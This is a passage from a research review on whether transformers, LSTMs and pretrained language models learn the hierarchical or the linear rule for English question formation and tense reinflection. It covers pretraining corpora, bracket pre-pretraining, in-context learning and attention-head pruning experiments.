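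Ginn then trained networks to detect agreement errors, using 2,400 sentences that the hierarchical and linear rules classify the same way. The networks were tested on sentences where the rules disagree and scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of errors detected. Tree Transformers scored 66.1% without pretraining and 66.7% with it, while ordinary transformers scored 67.4% and 65.5%, so the built-in phrases made hardly any difference. A network that consistently followed the linear rule would get all of these test sentences wrong, so none of the four had simply learned that rule.

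The training objective may have held all of these networks back. They learned to classify sentences as correct or incorrect, and Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained on a classification task didn't learn the hierarchical rule for questions. A Tree Transformer trained to predict every word of an ambiguous dataset would be a fairer comparison with the stack designs.

More recent designs infer better trees, but the trees are still unreliable. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared three designs that learn sentence structure without parses, training three copies of each on about 100 million tokens of English. Copies of the same design produced noticeably different trees for the same sentences. The trees would probably agree more if the design were finding the structure of English, though Arps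 and colleagues note that the structure may also be ambiguous.

The Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer (GPST), which uses a stack to combine words into phrases as it generates a sentence, was the most consistent of the three. It was the best at detecting errors involving distant brackets in artificial bracket strings longer than those in training. On a broad test of English grammar, GPST averaged 72.4%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary transformer, but it scored slightly higher on subject-verb agreement (87.6% against 85.6%). It also took nearly three times as long to train. These scores measure how well the networks learn grammar from ordinary text, not which rule they learn when the data allow both.

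The same applies to *StackTrans* (2025), which puts differentiable stacks between a transformer's layers. The paper reports that a version with 360 million weights outperformed several open models two to three times its size. This suggests that stacks can be useful in much larger networks than DuSell and Cotterell's, but it doesn't show whether such a stack would lead a network to favor MOVE-MAIN on ambiguous data.

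## Does training on natural language produce a preference for the hierarchical rule?

Most of the networks discussed so far started with random weights and learned only from an artificial dataset. A pretrained network first learns from ordinary text, often billions of words, which includes a great many relative clauses and questions. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions or passives.

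If a network pretrained on natural language learns MOVE-MAIN from ambiguous examples, its preference for the hierarchical rule may come from the pretraining text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. It also puts the amount of language a human learner needs at roughly 10 to 100 million words, compared with trillions for large language models. So it matters how much text, and what kind, a network needs before it prefers the hierarchical rule.

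### Pretrained networks on ambiguous data

Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned four encoder-decoder transformers: T5, BART, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. All four had been pretrained to repair damaged text. T5 and mT5 filled in missing stretches, while BART and mBART reconstructed the whole passage. As usual, the fine-tuning examples fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule.

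The table gives first-word accuracy for questions and object-noun accuracy for passives, both on the generalization sets.

| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

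The pretrained networks mastered the ordinary examples in a fraction of one pass through the data and preferred the hierarchical rule early on. Their figures are averaged over all of fine-tuning, so they don't depend on choosing a favorable stopping point. T5 and mT5 also got nearly every complete sentence right, except in German passives, whereas networks trained from scratch almost never did.

The weak result is mBART's 59% on English questions. In these data, every test sentence has one affirmative and one negative auxiliary, such as "has" and "hasn't", and each kind is the main auxiliary half of the time. A network that always fronted the affirmative one would score 50% while ignoring both structure and word order. (At its best point in fine-tuning, mBART did pass 90%.)

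Pretrained networks are also much larger and deeper than the ones trained from scratch, which could explain the gap. Mueller and colleagues trained the same designs from random weights for up to 500 passes through the data. These networks peaked at only 40% to 50% on English questions and got almost no complete sentences right. Size and depth alone therefore don't produce the preference, at least with a training objective that covers only the output.

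mT5 was pretrained on both English and German. To see what it had learned to do, the researchers fine-tuned it on English transformations and on copying German sentences, then tested it on German transformations. Forming a question takes the same steps in both languages. On German sentences with a relative clause on the subject, mT5 nearly always put the right auxiliary at the front but almost never deleted it from its old position. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study often made this kind of error in English.

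Forming a German passive takes steps that English doesn't require, since the noun phrases change case and the main verb moves to the end. mT5 moved the right noun phrase but otherwise applied the English steps to German words. It seems to have learned a list of operations on parts of the sentence rather than a general relation between active and passive sentences. Those operations still depended on structure, because mT5 had to identify the object before moving it.

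### Did the text contain the answer?

The pretraining text may have included examples that distinguish MOVE-MAIN from MOVE-FIRST, so a network could have learned which rule is correct before it saw the ambiguous fine-tuning data. Mueller and colleagues searched about 118 million English sentences from mT5's training corpus for statements next to their corresponding questions, both containing at least two different auxiliaries. They found 13 such pairs, all consistent with both rules.

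They then estimated how many decisive pairs mT5 would have encountered in all its English training text:

3.78 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup>) × (4.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 2

The first number is how many English sentences the network processed. The second is the rate of statement-question pairs, and the third is the share of sentences that have a relative clause on the subject and at least one auxiliary. Multiplying the second and third numbers assumes they are independent.

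Two examples in almost four billion sentences can't explain the result. But the search covered only one kind of decisive evidence. The question "Is the bird that is singing lonely?" supports MOVE-MAIN even without the matching statement, and a network that learns by filling gaps in text can learn from it. By the same estimates, mT5 processed about 17 million sentences with a relative clause on the subject and an auxiliary somewhere. If one in a thousand of these was a decisive question, mT5 processed about 17,000 of them. The search results make it unlikely that mT5 copied the transformation from ready-made pairs, but they don't show that the text was ambiguous between the hierarchical and linear rules.

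Yedetore and colleagues summarize a similar dispute among linguists about children. Pullum and Scholz (2002) challenged the claim that people almost never hear or read decisive sentences. They found examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and, arguably, in speech to children. Legate and Yang (2002) replied that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children, which is too few to support the hierarchical rule.

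In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) count 0.22% in a corpus meant to resemble a child's whole experience of language. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this corpus adds film subtitles, adult conversation, stories and simple encyclopedia articles to speech addressed to children.

Neither figure settles the matter, since a small percentage can still be a fair number of sentences. Sentences in the North American part of CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children, average about five words. Ten million words of such speech would contain about two million sentences, and 0.1% of that is about 2,000. Whether 2,000 examples spread over several years are many or few depends on what the learner does with each one.

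### Depth, width and the kind of text

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) asked which features of a pretrained network and its pretraining text make the hierarchical preference more likely. They began with versions of T5 that other researchers had pretrained on 34 billion words of web text and fine-tuned each on the English questions and passives.

Depth mattered more than size. Removing layers reduced full-sentence accuracy much more than removing a similar number of weights by making the layers narrower. The slope of accuracy against number of weights was 0.70 when the number of layers varied, 0.25 when the width of the feed-forward part of each layer varied, and 0.13 when the length of the word vectors varied. A shallow, wide network with four layers in each half did no better on questions than a deeper, narrower one with fewer weights, and did worse on passives.

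They then pretrained their own networks on two small corpora, CHILDES (about 5 million words of speech to children) and a sample of Wikipedia (10 million words). The two had a similar number of sentences, but Wikipedia's are longer. The table gives first-word accuracy on the withheld questions.

| Layers in each half | Pretrained on CHILDES | Pretrained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
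| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

The benefit of depth levels off at about eight layers, but accuracy doesn't collapse in the deepest network the way it did in Murty and colleagues' experiments with networks trained from scratch. Making the eight-layer network wider than the version in the table lowered its CHILDES score, and the widest version scored 57%.

The advantage of child-directed speech is striking because the networks were trained on only half as many words of it. In a further experiment with eight-layer networks, the right auxiliary came first in 67% of questions after training on 100 million words of web text, but in only 27% after training on 100 million words of Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, the networks needed a billion words to get more than half of the questions right by this measure. With Simple Wikipedia, which has shorter sentences and a smaller vocabulary,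 they needed only about 100 million.

Adding CHILDES to the larger corpora lowered the score from 67% to 60% with web text and from 27% to 20% with Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen suggest that the styles may be too different for a network to learn from both at once, and that it might be better to train on child-directed speech first and harder text later.

The size of the CHILDES advantage is uncertain. The researchers pretrained each network only once, so the differences between networks partly reflect their random starting weights. They also chose the number of pretraining steps based on how the CHILDES networks did on the transformation tasks, then used the same number for Wikipedia, which favors CHILDES. Finally, the eight-layer network pretrained on Wikipedia got 46% after 10 million words but 27% after 100 million, so something other than the amount and simplicity of the text must be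 affecting the Wikipedia scores.

CHILDES may help partly because it contains many questions. Yedetore and colleagues extracted 13,588 yes/no questions from a parsed portion of CHILDES with 189,359 sentences, about 7% of the total. Encyclopedias contain very few. A network pretrained on CHILDES has seen far more sentences that begin with an auxiliary, even if nearly all of those questions fit both rules. Question frequency can't be the full explanation, because pretraining on Simple Wikipedia worked better than pretraining on ordinary Wikipedia, and Simple Wikipedia presumably contains few questions too. Nobody has separated the effect of simple sentences from that of frequent questions.

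### Why did another study of CHILDES find the linear rule?

Yedetore and colleagues, whose networks favored the linear rule, also trained them on 8.5 million words from CHILDES, excluding the children's own speech. They trained ten two-layer LSTMs and ten four-layer transformers to predict the next word.

The networks learned the text well by the usual measure, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. The LSTMs had a perplexity of 20.05 and the transformers 19.69, compared with 24.37 for a good model that uses only the four preceding words. The networks also passed many tests of other grammatical patterns.

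The first test of questions gave each network six candidate questions derived from one statement, such as "the dog who has seen a boy did try". Each candidate put either the first auxiliary ("has") or the main auxiliary ("did") at the front, and deleted the first, the main or neither from its original position.

| Candidate | Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary deleted |
|---|---|---|
| did the dog who has seen a boy try? | Main | Main |
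| has the dog who has seen a boy try? | First | Main |
| has the dog who seen a boy did try? | First | First |

The networks chose the correct question, at the top of the table, second least often. They most often chose the middle one. Even counting the version that fronts the main auxiliary and deletes nothing, LSTMs made a hierarchical choice 26% of the time and transformers 27%, below the 33% expected from picking at random.

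It is less clear that the network's favorite, the middle candidate, shows a linear rule. The network's input was each question without the statement, so "first auxiliary" describes only how the experimenters built the question. The middle candidate repeats the auxiliary from the relative clause and is otherwise identical to the correct question, so a network that favors repeated words would choose it too. Still, a network that had learned the structure of questions would have detected that "has" doesn't go with "try".

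The second test avoids this problem. Yedetore and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 real questions from CHILDES, each paired with its statement. Some networks learned only this task, and others first learned to predict CHILDES text. On new questions from the same source, the networks almost always got the first word right. On artificial sentences where the two rules give different results, they followed MOVE-FIRST more often than MOVE-MAIN. Predicting CHILDES text first made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

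The networks' choices also depended on which auxiliaries were in the sentence. With some pairs they usually moved the first one, with others they moved the same word wherever it was, and with others again they produced an auxiliary that wasn't in the statement. Frank and Mathis's network had done something similar. (DuSell and Cotterell's introduction lists Yedetore and colleagues' study among those where pretraining on large corpora led to hierarchical generalization, which is a mistake.)

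The two studies used the same sort of text but differed in almost everything else, which could explain why one resulted in 73% hierarchical first words and the other in a linear preference.

| | Mueller and Linzen | Yedetore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the network learns from CHILDES | To fill in missing stretches | To predict the next word |
| Network with the results above | Encoder-decoder transformer, eight layers in each half | Transformer with four layers, LSTM with two |
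| Training on questions | 100,000 artificial examples | 10,870 real questions |
| Copying task | Yes, including relative clauses on the subject | No |

The copying task may be the most important of these differences. It trains the network on center-embedded statements, and none of Qin and colleagues' networks learned MOVE-MAIN without them. The only complex sentences in Yedetore and colleagues' training data were those that adults happened to say to small children. Copying isn't enough by itself, since the transformers trained from scratch were given the same task. CHILDES must also have contributed something, though perhaps it helps only when combined with training on complex statements.

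Depth may matter as well. Mueller and Linzen's shallowest CHILDES network scored 49%, about what a network would get by always fronting the affirmative auxiliary. Even at their best score, 73%, the first word was wrong in more than a quarter of the questions. Their results are therefore closer to those of Yedetore and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Yet Mueller and Linzen conclude that transformers may need less data than researchers had thought, while Yedetore and colleagues call for stronger biases.

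Finding out which difference is responsible would require giving one study's pretrained networks the other study's question training. Yedetore and colleagues also point out that any network trained only on text lacks input such as intonation, the visible scene and contact with other people.

### Taking the decisive sentences out

Yang and colleagues controlled the evidence in the text directly. They built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range meant to cover children's language experience up to age five. They made two versions of each, one without the decisive sentences their filters could find and one with those sentences at their natural rate. They also built Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes. They made no filtered version at 100 million words.

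Their test uses pairs such as "will the man who did read the book leave?" and "did the man who read the book will leave?" A network passes if it assigns the grammatical question a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. They trained three copies of each transformer and LSTM. They also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four and cannot represent a clause.

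| Words of text | Transformer, decisive sentences removed | Transformer, decisive sentences kept | Transformer, Wikipedia | 5-gram model, decisive sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 54.1% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| 100 million | – | 51.9% | 60.4% | – |

A transformer trained with a couple of decisive sentences in every thousand performed almost the same as one trained with none. So the frequency of these sentences, which Pullum and Scholz disputed with Legate and Yang, may not matter much at these rates, at least for this kind of learner.

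Yang and colleagues conclude from the first column that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, because the scores are reliably above 50%. That conclusion is hard to accept for questions, because the 5-gram model, which can't have learned a hierarchical rule, did better than the transformer at every size when both trained on the filtered text. The 5-gram model can only have reached scores like 57% or 61% by using short word sequences, and the transformer could be using the same cues. The transformers' scores also did not rise with more child-style text. On questions with an object relative clause, like "will the man who the boy did see leave?", they were still close to guessing at 100 million words.

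(The paper's other phenomena look better for the transformer. On reflexives such as "himself", for example, it improved from 53% to 73% as the unfiltered text grew, while the 5-gram model stayed below 50%.)

These results also don't reproduce the advantage of child-directed speech. According to the paper's discussion, networks trained on the child-style corpora did better on questions than those trained on Wikipedia, but in its accuracy table, the Wikipedia-trained transformers and LSTMs did better at every size. This isn't a failed replication of Mueller and Linzen, because the corpora are more mixed than CHILDES and the networks judge two finished questions instead of performing a transformation, but it makes the advantage look less general.

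Much more text does help. GPT-2, which has the same design but trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on the question pairs.

### Training on brackets before English

If small amounts of text don't produce the preference, training a network on nested structures first might help. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on strings from artificial languages before training them on English, a step they call pre-pretraining. They compared four artificial languages.

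| Language | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | Nested brackets of one type |
| *k*-Dyck | ([{}]) | Nested brackets of several types |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | ([)] | Brackets of several types that may cross |
| *ww* | 123123 | A string followed by its copy |

With a network of 160 million weights and about 665 million tokens of web text, 500 initial steps on *k*-Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language, gave the best results. The network then predicted English better than one that had started with English or one that had spent the extra 500 steps on more English. It also did better on BLiMP, a broad test of choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Random strings made the network worse, so not just any warm-up helps, and too many steps on brackets also did harm. A network with a billion weights reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens when trained on brackets first.

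Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to hierarchical structure in languages that a transformer can learn reliably. The results fit this explanation only loosely. The language that helped most allows brackets to cross, which a strict hierarchy forbids, and all four languages raised the BLiMP score, including *ww*, which has no nesting. Some of the grammatical improvement must come from practice in linking distant symbols, whether or not the links are nested.

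The study didn't include questions or tense reinflection, so it can't show whether brackets make a network prefer MOVE-MAIN. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained small transformers on a shuffled bracket language for 2,000 steps and then on 10 million words of child-style text. They also tried a transformer whose attention learns to follow parse trees, and one that imitates a child's limited memory by attending mostly to nearby words at first. These changes improved the networks' grammar in general but didn't consistently improve performance on the four phenomena in their test, which include questions, so a network can apparently get better at grammar overall without learning the right rule for questions.

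### Putting the examples in a prompt

A large language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families up to eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense reinflection. They tested each model on 100 ordinary sentences and 100 for which the two rules give different outputs.

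All the models except GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo handled ordinary sentences well. Their performance varied widely on sentences that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one, and the largest models weren't always the best. These models must have processed enormous numbers of English questions, so it's surprising that they formed ungrammatical ones at all.

When the models got questions wrong, they tended to front the affirmative auxiliary wherever it was, so that "the unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" became a question beginning with "has". Most of their mistakes on questions did not follow MOVE-FIRST. Half of the auxiliaries in the prompt's examples were negative, so the models can't have learned this tendency from the prompt. The researchers suggest that it comes from ordinary text, where affirmative auxiliaries are more common, especially at the start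 of a question. On tense, the mistakes followed AGREE-RECENT, although every model got more than half of the verbs right.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues think that training on computer code helps, perhaps because programs are full of nested structures. The GPT-3.5 model trained most heavily on code did better than the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and CodeLlama beat the larger Llama 2 on questions. The second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because CodeLlama had also been trained to follow instructions and the researchers compressed Llama 2 to fit it on their hardware. They also found that a GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback generalized worse than related models, but they call this finding preliminary.

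Researchers also tried prompts that spell out intermediate steps. In one version, each example included a few lines of Python that stored the main subject, main verb phrase and object in variables with those names, then assembled the question from them. For question formation, intermediate steps tended to improve results on ordinary sentences but not on those where the two rules give different answers. With the Python prompt, GPT-4 scored 97%, and 96% when the variable names were replaced with nonsense words like "wug". The GPT-3.5 code model fell from 97% to 76%. The high scores are weak evidence of a preference for either rule, though, because a prompt that labels the main subject and verb phrase already supplies part of the parse.

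All ten models are now several generations old. Yang and colleagues ran the much newer GPT-5.4 on their pairs to check the test's quality, and it chose the grammatical sentence over 90% of the time for every type of question. This confirms that GPT-5.4 can usually tell grammatical English questions from ungrammatical ones, but it doesn't show whether the model would use that ability when the examples in a prompt also fit a simpler pattern.

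## Do both rules exist inside the same network?

A network that always moves the first auxiliary may still contain the information needed to move the main one, as the classifiers in the 2018 experiments with recurrent networks suggested. Ahuja and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in transformers by switching off some attention heads in language models trained on ambiguous questions and testing the remaining subnetworks.

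### How to prune attention heads

The question-forming transformers have six layers with eight heads each, or 48 heads in all. Pruning them takes four steps:

1. Freeze every weight in the trained network.
2. Attach a gate to each head and multiply the head's output by it. A gate of 1 leaves the head as it was, and a gate of 0 silences it.
3. Train the 48 gates for 10,000 steps on the network's choice of the first auxiliary in the question, with a penalty for every gate that stays open.
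4. Stop when every gate is either fully open or fully closed, and test the network with only the open heads.

The training in step 3 reduces

L = L<sub>task</sub> + λ × (expected number of open gates)

where L<sub>task</sub> measures errors on the auxiliary and λ is 0.015. A gate that is simply open or closed can't change gradually, so the method treats each gate as random and adjusts the probability that it is open. A head that helps less than it costs ends up closed.

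Ahuja and colleagues used three versions of the procedure, which differ only in the examples used to compute L<sub>task</sub>. The last column gives first-word accuracy on the generalization set for a network trained for 15,000 steps. Before pruning, this network scored 30%.

| Procedure | Examples used | What the gates learn to do | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-prune | Ambiguous training data | Choose the right auxiliary | 23% |
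| Gen-prune | 100 examples from the generalization set | Choose the MOVE-MAIN auxiliary | 100% |
| Train\Gen-prune | Both | Choose the right auxiliary in the training data, but avoid the MOVE-MAIN auxiliary in the other 100 examples | 0% |

Train-prune removed about 80% of the heads without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The subnetwork from Train\Gen-prune also scored 100% on the in-distribution test set, as a network using MOVE-FIRST would. The same frozen weights could therefore produce either a perfect hierarchical score or a perfect linear one, depending on which heads were active.

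### When each subnetwork appears

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning on versions of the network saved every 1,000 steps. A subnetwork that behaves like MOVE-FIRST appears at about 6,000 steps. One that behaves like MOVE-MAIN appears at about 9,000, when the full network still gets only 5% of the withheld questions right. Pruning can find both until the end of training, even as the full network moves towards the hierarchical rule. In the first third of training, it occasionally misses the linear subnetwork.

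At 9,000 steps, the network hasn't yet finished its first pass through the training data, so it may have the parts for MOVE-MAIN very early. Structural grokking would then take so long because these parts are slow to outweigh the others, not because the network is slow to build them. That would explain how a network can change its rule after the training error has leveled off. It would also fit the unstable runs that Qin and colleagues recorded, since a small shift in the balance between two intact subnetworks could reverse most of the answers.

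The results for tense reinflection and simple agreement were similar. For tense, the gates had to learn from every word of the output, and maximizing the error on the withheld examples made pruning unstable. The researchers instead wrote the AGREE-RECENT answers for 1% of the generalization set and trained the gates so that the network would produce them.

### Does pruning find the rules or create them?

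With 48 gates there are about 280 trillion possible subnetworks, and Gen-prune searches them using some of the test answers. It might find one that gives the MOVE-MAIN answer even though the full network never computes anything like it.

The hierarchical subnetwork must do more than memorize examples or front the second auxiliary instead of the first. Gates trained on 100 examples gave the right auxiliary on the whole generalization set of 10,000, which rules out memorization. Fronting the second auxiliary is a more plausible explanation, since the main auxiliary comes second in the withheld questions and this rule would score 100% on them. But it would fail on ordinary statements like "the newts do see my yak who does fly", where the main auxiliary comes first. Ahuja and colleagues report that from about 9,000 steps the subnetwork scores 100% on ordinary questions too, although Gen-prune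 doesn't use any.

The evidence for the linear subnetwork is less specific. Train\Gen-prune trains the gates to make the network avoid the correct auxiliary, regardless of what it produces instead, so a score of 0% doesn't show whether it produced the first auxiliary or some other word. The tense experiment gives more specific evidence because its gates were trained to produce the linear answer. For questions, both searches also used only the first word, so neither shows that a subnetwork could form the rest of the question by its rule.

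Three control experiments test whether pruning can produce these scores from any network.

| Network | Subnetwork sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | Either | 25% on both test sets, the same as guessing |
| Trained with 10,000 extra questions that only MOVE-MAIN fits | Linear | Not found in 128 combinations of pruning settings |
| Trained with 10,000 extra questions that only MOVE-FIRST fits | Hierarchical | None that also formed ordinary questions correctly |

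The random networks are a weak control because they can't form questions at all, so they have no existing ability for pruning to redirect. The second control is better because the network has learned the task. Across the 128 combinations of learning rate, penalty and number of pruning steps, the lowest score on the withheld questions was still about 25%, whereas a linear subnetwork would score 0%.

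The third control answers the objection most directly. The network trained with extra MOVE-FIRST examples scores 0% on the withheld questions, and the network trained on ambiguous data scores almost the same, 5%, at 9,000 steps. Both were trained to copy statements with a relative clause on the subject. Yet Gen-prune finds a perfect MOVE-MAIN subnetwork only in the ambiguously trained network, so the method must be detecting a real difference in the weights.

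This control also shows that the worry was reasonable, because later in training Gen-prune found subnetworks that scored higher on the withheld questions but did very badly on ordinary ones. Pruning can push a network some way towards the answers it is given, and a test on ordinary questions is needed to detect this.

None of the controls shows that the full network uses the hierarchical subnetwork. As *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out, training doesn't normally prepare a transformer to work with a head missing. Closing heads changes the input to every later layer, so the remaining heads may do something they never do in the full network. (The same paper discusses pruning methods that let the remaining heads adapt, after which they may no longer correspond to the original ones. Ahuja and colleagues avoid that problem by freezing the weights.)

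One could test whether a network uses both rules by taking one that has come to follow MOVE-MAIN, disabling only the heads in its hierarchical subnetwork, and checking whether it goes back to MOVE-FIRST. Without such a test, there is good evidence that training on ambiguous data can leave a network with the parts for both rules, but much weaker evidence that the network runs both whenever it forms a question.

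### Networks with one head per layer

Transformers with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same results as those with 8. But with one head per layer, pruning found neither subnetwork on average across five seeds. The single-head networks still had a first-word accuracy of about 70% on the withheld questions, higher than the 60% for networks with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues leave the behavior of the single-head networks as an open question.

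The method may be too coarse for them. Six layers with one head each have only six gates and 64 possible subnetworks, and if one head contributes to both rules, no setting of its gate can separate the two. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence, from a different task, that heads can overlap in this way. Heads with the same average attention pattern behaved differently on individual inputs, and their joint effect wasn't the sum of their separate effects.

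Pruning parts of attention heads might separate the rules, but finer pruning strengthens the earlier objection. In *The Heuristic Core* (2024), Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen avoid pruning individual weights partly because that method is flexible enough to find subnetworks that behave nothing like the original network.

The single-head result also limits what the subnetworks can explain. Ahuja and colleagues argue that ambiguous data cause both subnetworks to form, and the single-head networks were also trained on ambiguous data. If the subnetworks are absent from these networks, rather than missed by this method, a network can prefer the hierarchical rule without them.

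### Do the subnetworks compete?

Ahuja and colleagues describe the two subnetworks as competing throughout training. They took the idea of pruning to find subnetworks from *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023), which studied classic grokking. In that study, the network receives 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of three of them. It has to learn which three positions matter from 1,000 examples.

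The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Before it generalizes, its predictions depend on a dense subnetwork of many neurons. Afterwards, six or eight neurons are enough to reproduce its predictions. Shortly before the network generalizes, the weights of those neurons grow rapidly, while the weights of most others shrink towards zero.

Merrill and colleagues' criterion for a subnetwork is stricter in one way. They remove the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and keep the smallest number *k* for which

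f<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = f(*x*) for every input *x* in the chosen data

where f is the prediction of the full network and f<sub>k</sub> that of the *k* neurons that remain. A subnetwork found this way has to match what the network actually does. Gen-prune looks for a match with the experimenter's answers instead, and at 9,000 steps its subnetwork disagrees with the full network on about 95% of the withheld questions.

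In Merrill and colleagues' networks, the sparse subnetwork takes over and the dense one fades, whereas the linear subnetwork for questions survives to the end of training. They attribute the fading to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that still applies when the training error is almost zero. The linear rule also fits the ambiguous questions, so it never raises the training error on them.

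Bhaskar and colleagues tested the competition account on BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, and rejected it. They fine-tuned BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. A network that relies on shared words will wrongly classify "the doctor advised the president" as implying "the president advised the doctor". As in structural grokking, accuracy on such misleading pairs rose long after accuracy on ordinary pairs had levelled off.

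They then pruned half of the network's components in 12 separate runs with different seeds. All 12 subnetworks scored within about three percentage points of the full network on ordinary pairs, but their scores on one kind of misleading pair ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. These results resemble what Ahuja and colleagues found. But nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including smaller ones that failed on nearly all misleading pairs. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, as the faulty shortcut requires.

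When Bhaskar and colleagues switched off three of these nine heads, accuracy on pairs like the doctor and the president fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by only 2.9 points. If the heads belonged to a competing solution, removing them should have helped. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the network first learns a core of simple heads and later adds others that depend on the core's output. As the network learned to handle misleading pairs, more components were needed to match its performance on them, whereas Merrill and colleagues' networks came to depend on fewer neurons.

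Something similar could happen with questions. MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN both require the network to find the auxiliaries, so a head that picks them out would be useful for either rule, and Ahuja and colleagues' method allows the two subnetworks to share heads. "Coexisting" is therefore a safer description than "competing". The comparison has limits, since BERT had learned from natural text before it was trained on this task. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained their gates to imitate the full network, which makes them unlikely to find a subnetwork that generalizes better than the full network, whereas Gen-prune did find one.

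### Attention patterns and direct edits

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network follows using only its attention on ordinary examples. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fit both a counting rule (as many closing parentheses as opening ones) and a hierarchical rule (every parenthesis properly nested). The string "())(" separates the rules, because the count is right but the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

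Some attention heads consistently gave either more or less attention to positions where the string up to that point had more closing parentheses than opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled these heads, they found that some kinds had been suppressing the rule.

They also trained 79 transformers on question formation. A hierarchical attention pattern again predicted which networks would follow MOVE-MAIN, but disabling part of a network (ablation) did not change its answers on the withheld questions. Ahuja and colleagues could move the score from 30% to either extreme by disabling heads, but they used an algorithm to search for the combination with the greatest effect. Disabling fewer heads may change nothing if other heads can do the same work.

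The parenthesis networks provide separate evidence that a network can contain a rule that doesn't show on ordinary examples. A few one-layer networks judged the deciding strings by their first symbol alone. That rule gets half of the unbalanced training-type strings wrong, but these networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, so they must have used another method for those. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. It survived only in networks trained without weight decay, so it is worth repeating the pruning experiment on question-forming networks trained with different amounts of weight decay to see whether the linear subnetwork survives.

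Work on pretrained models gives more evidence of shared parts. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) found that a few heads took part in every agreement setting it tested, and that performance dropped drastically without them. But GPT-2 was trained on ordinary English, so this result can't show what a model would learn from ambiguous data.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues edit what a network represents instead of removing parts of it. They approximate the network's vector for an input as

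E ≈ W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + b

where f<sub>i</sub> is a vector for a word, r<sub>i</sub> is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b reshape the sum to fit the network. Large language models behaved almost the same when the researchers replaced their own vectors with these approximations.

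The researchers could then change a single role. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is better evidence than pruning that the network uses these roles, because a specific edit has the effect that the theory predicts. The language models in the study learned from natural text, but researchers could also apply the method to a transformer trained on ambiguous questions. Editing only an auxiliary's place in the clause structure, and then only its place in the word order, would show which of the two the network relies on when it forms a question.

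## Is the hierarchical rule the simpler explanation of the data?

A network that has the parts for both rules still comes to favor one of them, perhaps because that rule is simpler. Earlier work that Ahuja and colleagues cite uses such a simplicity bias to explain why neural networks generalize when they could memorize their training data. But MOVE-FIRST looks like the simpler rule. It needs only the order of the words, while MOVE-MAIN needs phrases and clauses, which nobody can see or hear in a sentence. Chomsky called the linear rule "more elementary". It is therefore unclear why a learner biased towards simplicity would end up with the hierarchical rule.

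Ahuja and colleagues base their answer on the fact that a language model has to predict every word, not just the auxiliary. A description without phrases needs a separate linear rule for each dependency between words, so the hierarchical description might be simpler for whole sentences.

They tested this idea with a method from *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011), which had made a similar argument about children.

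### Two kinds of grammar

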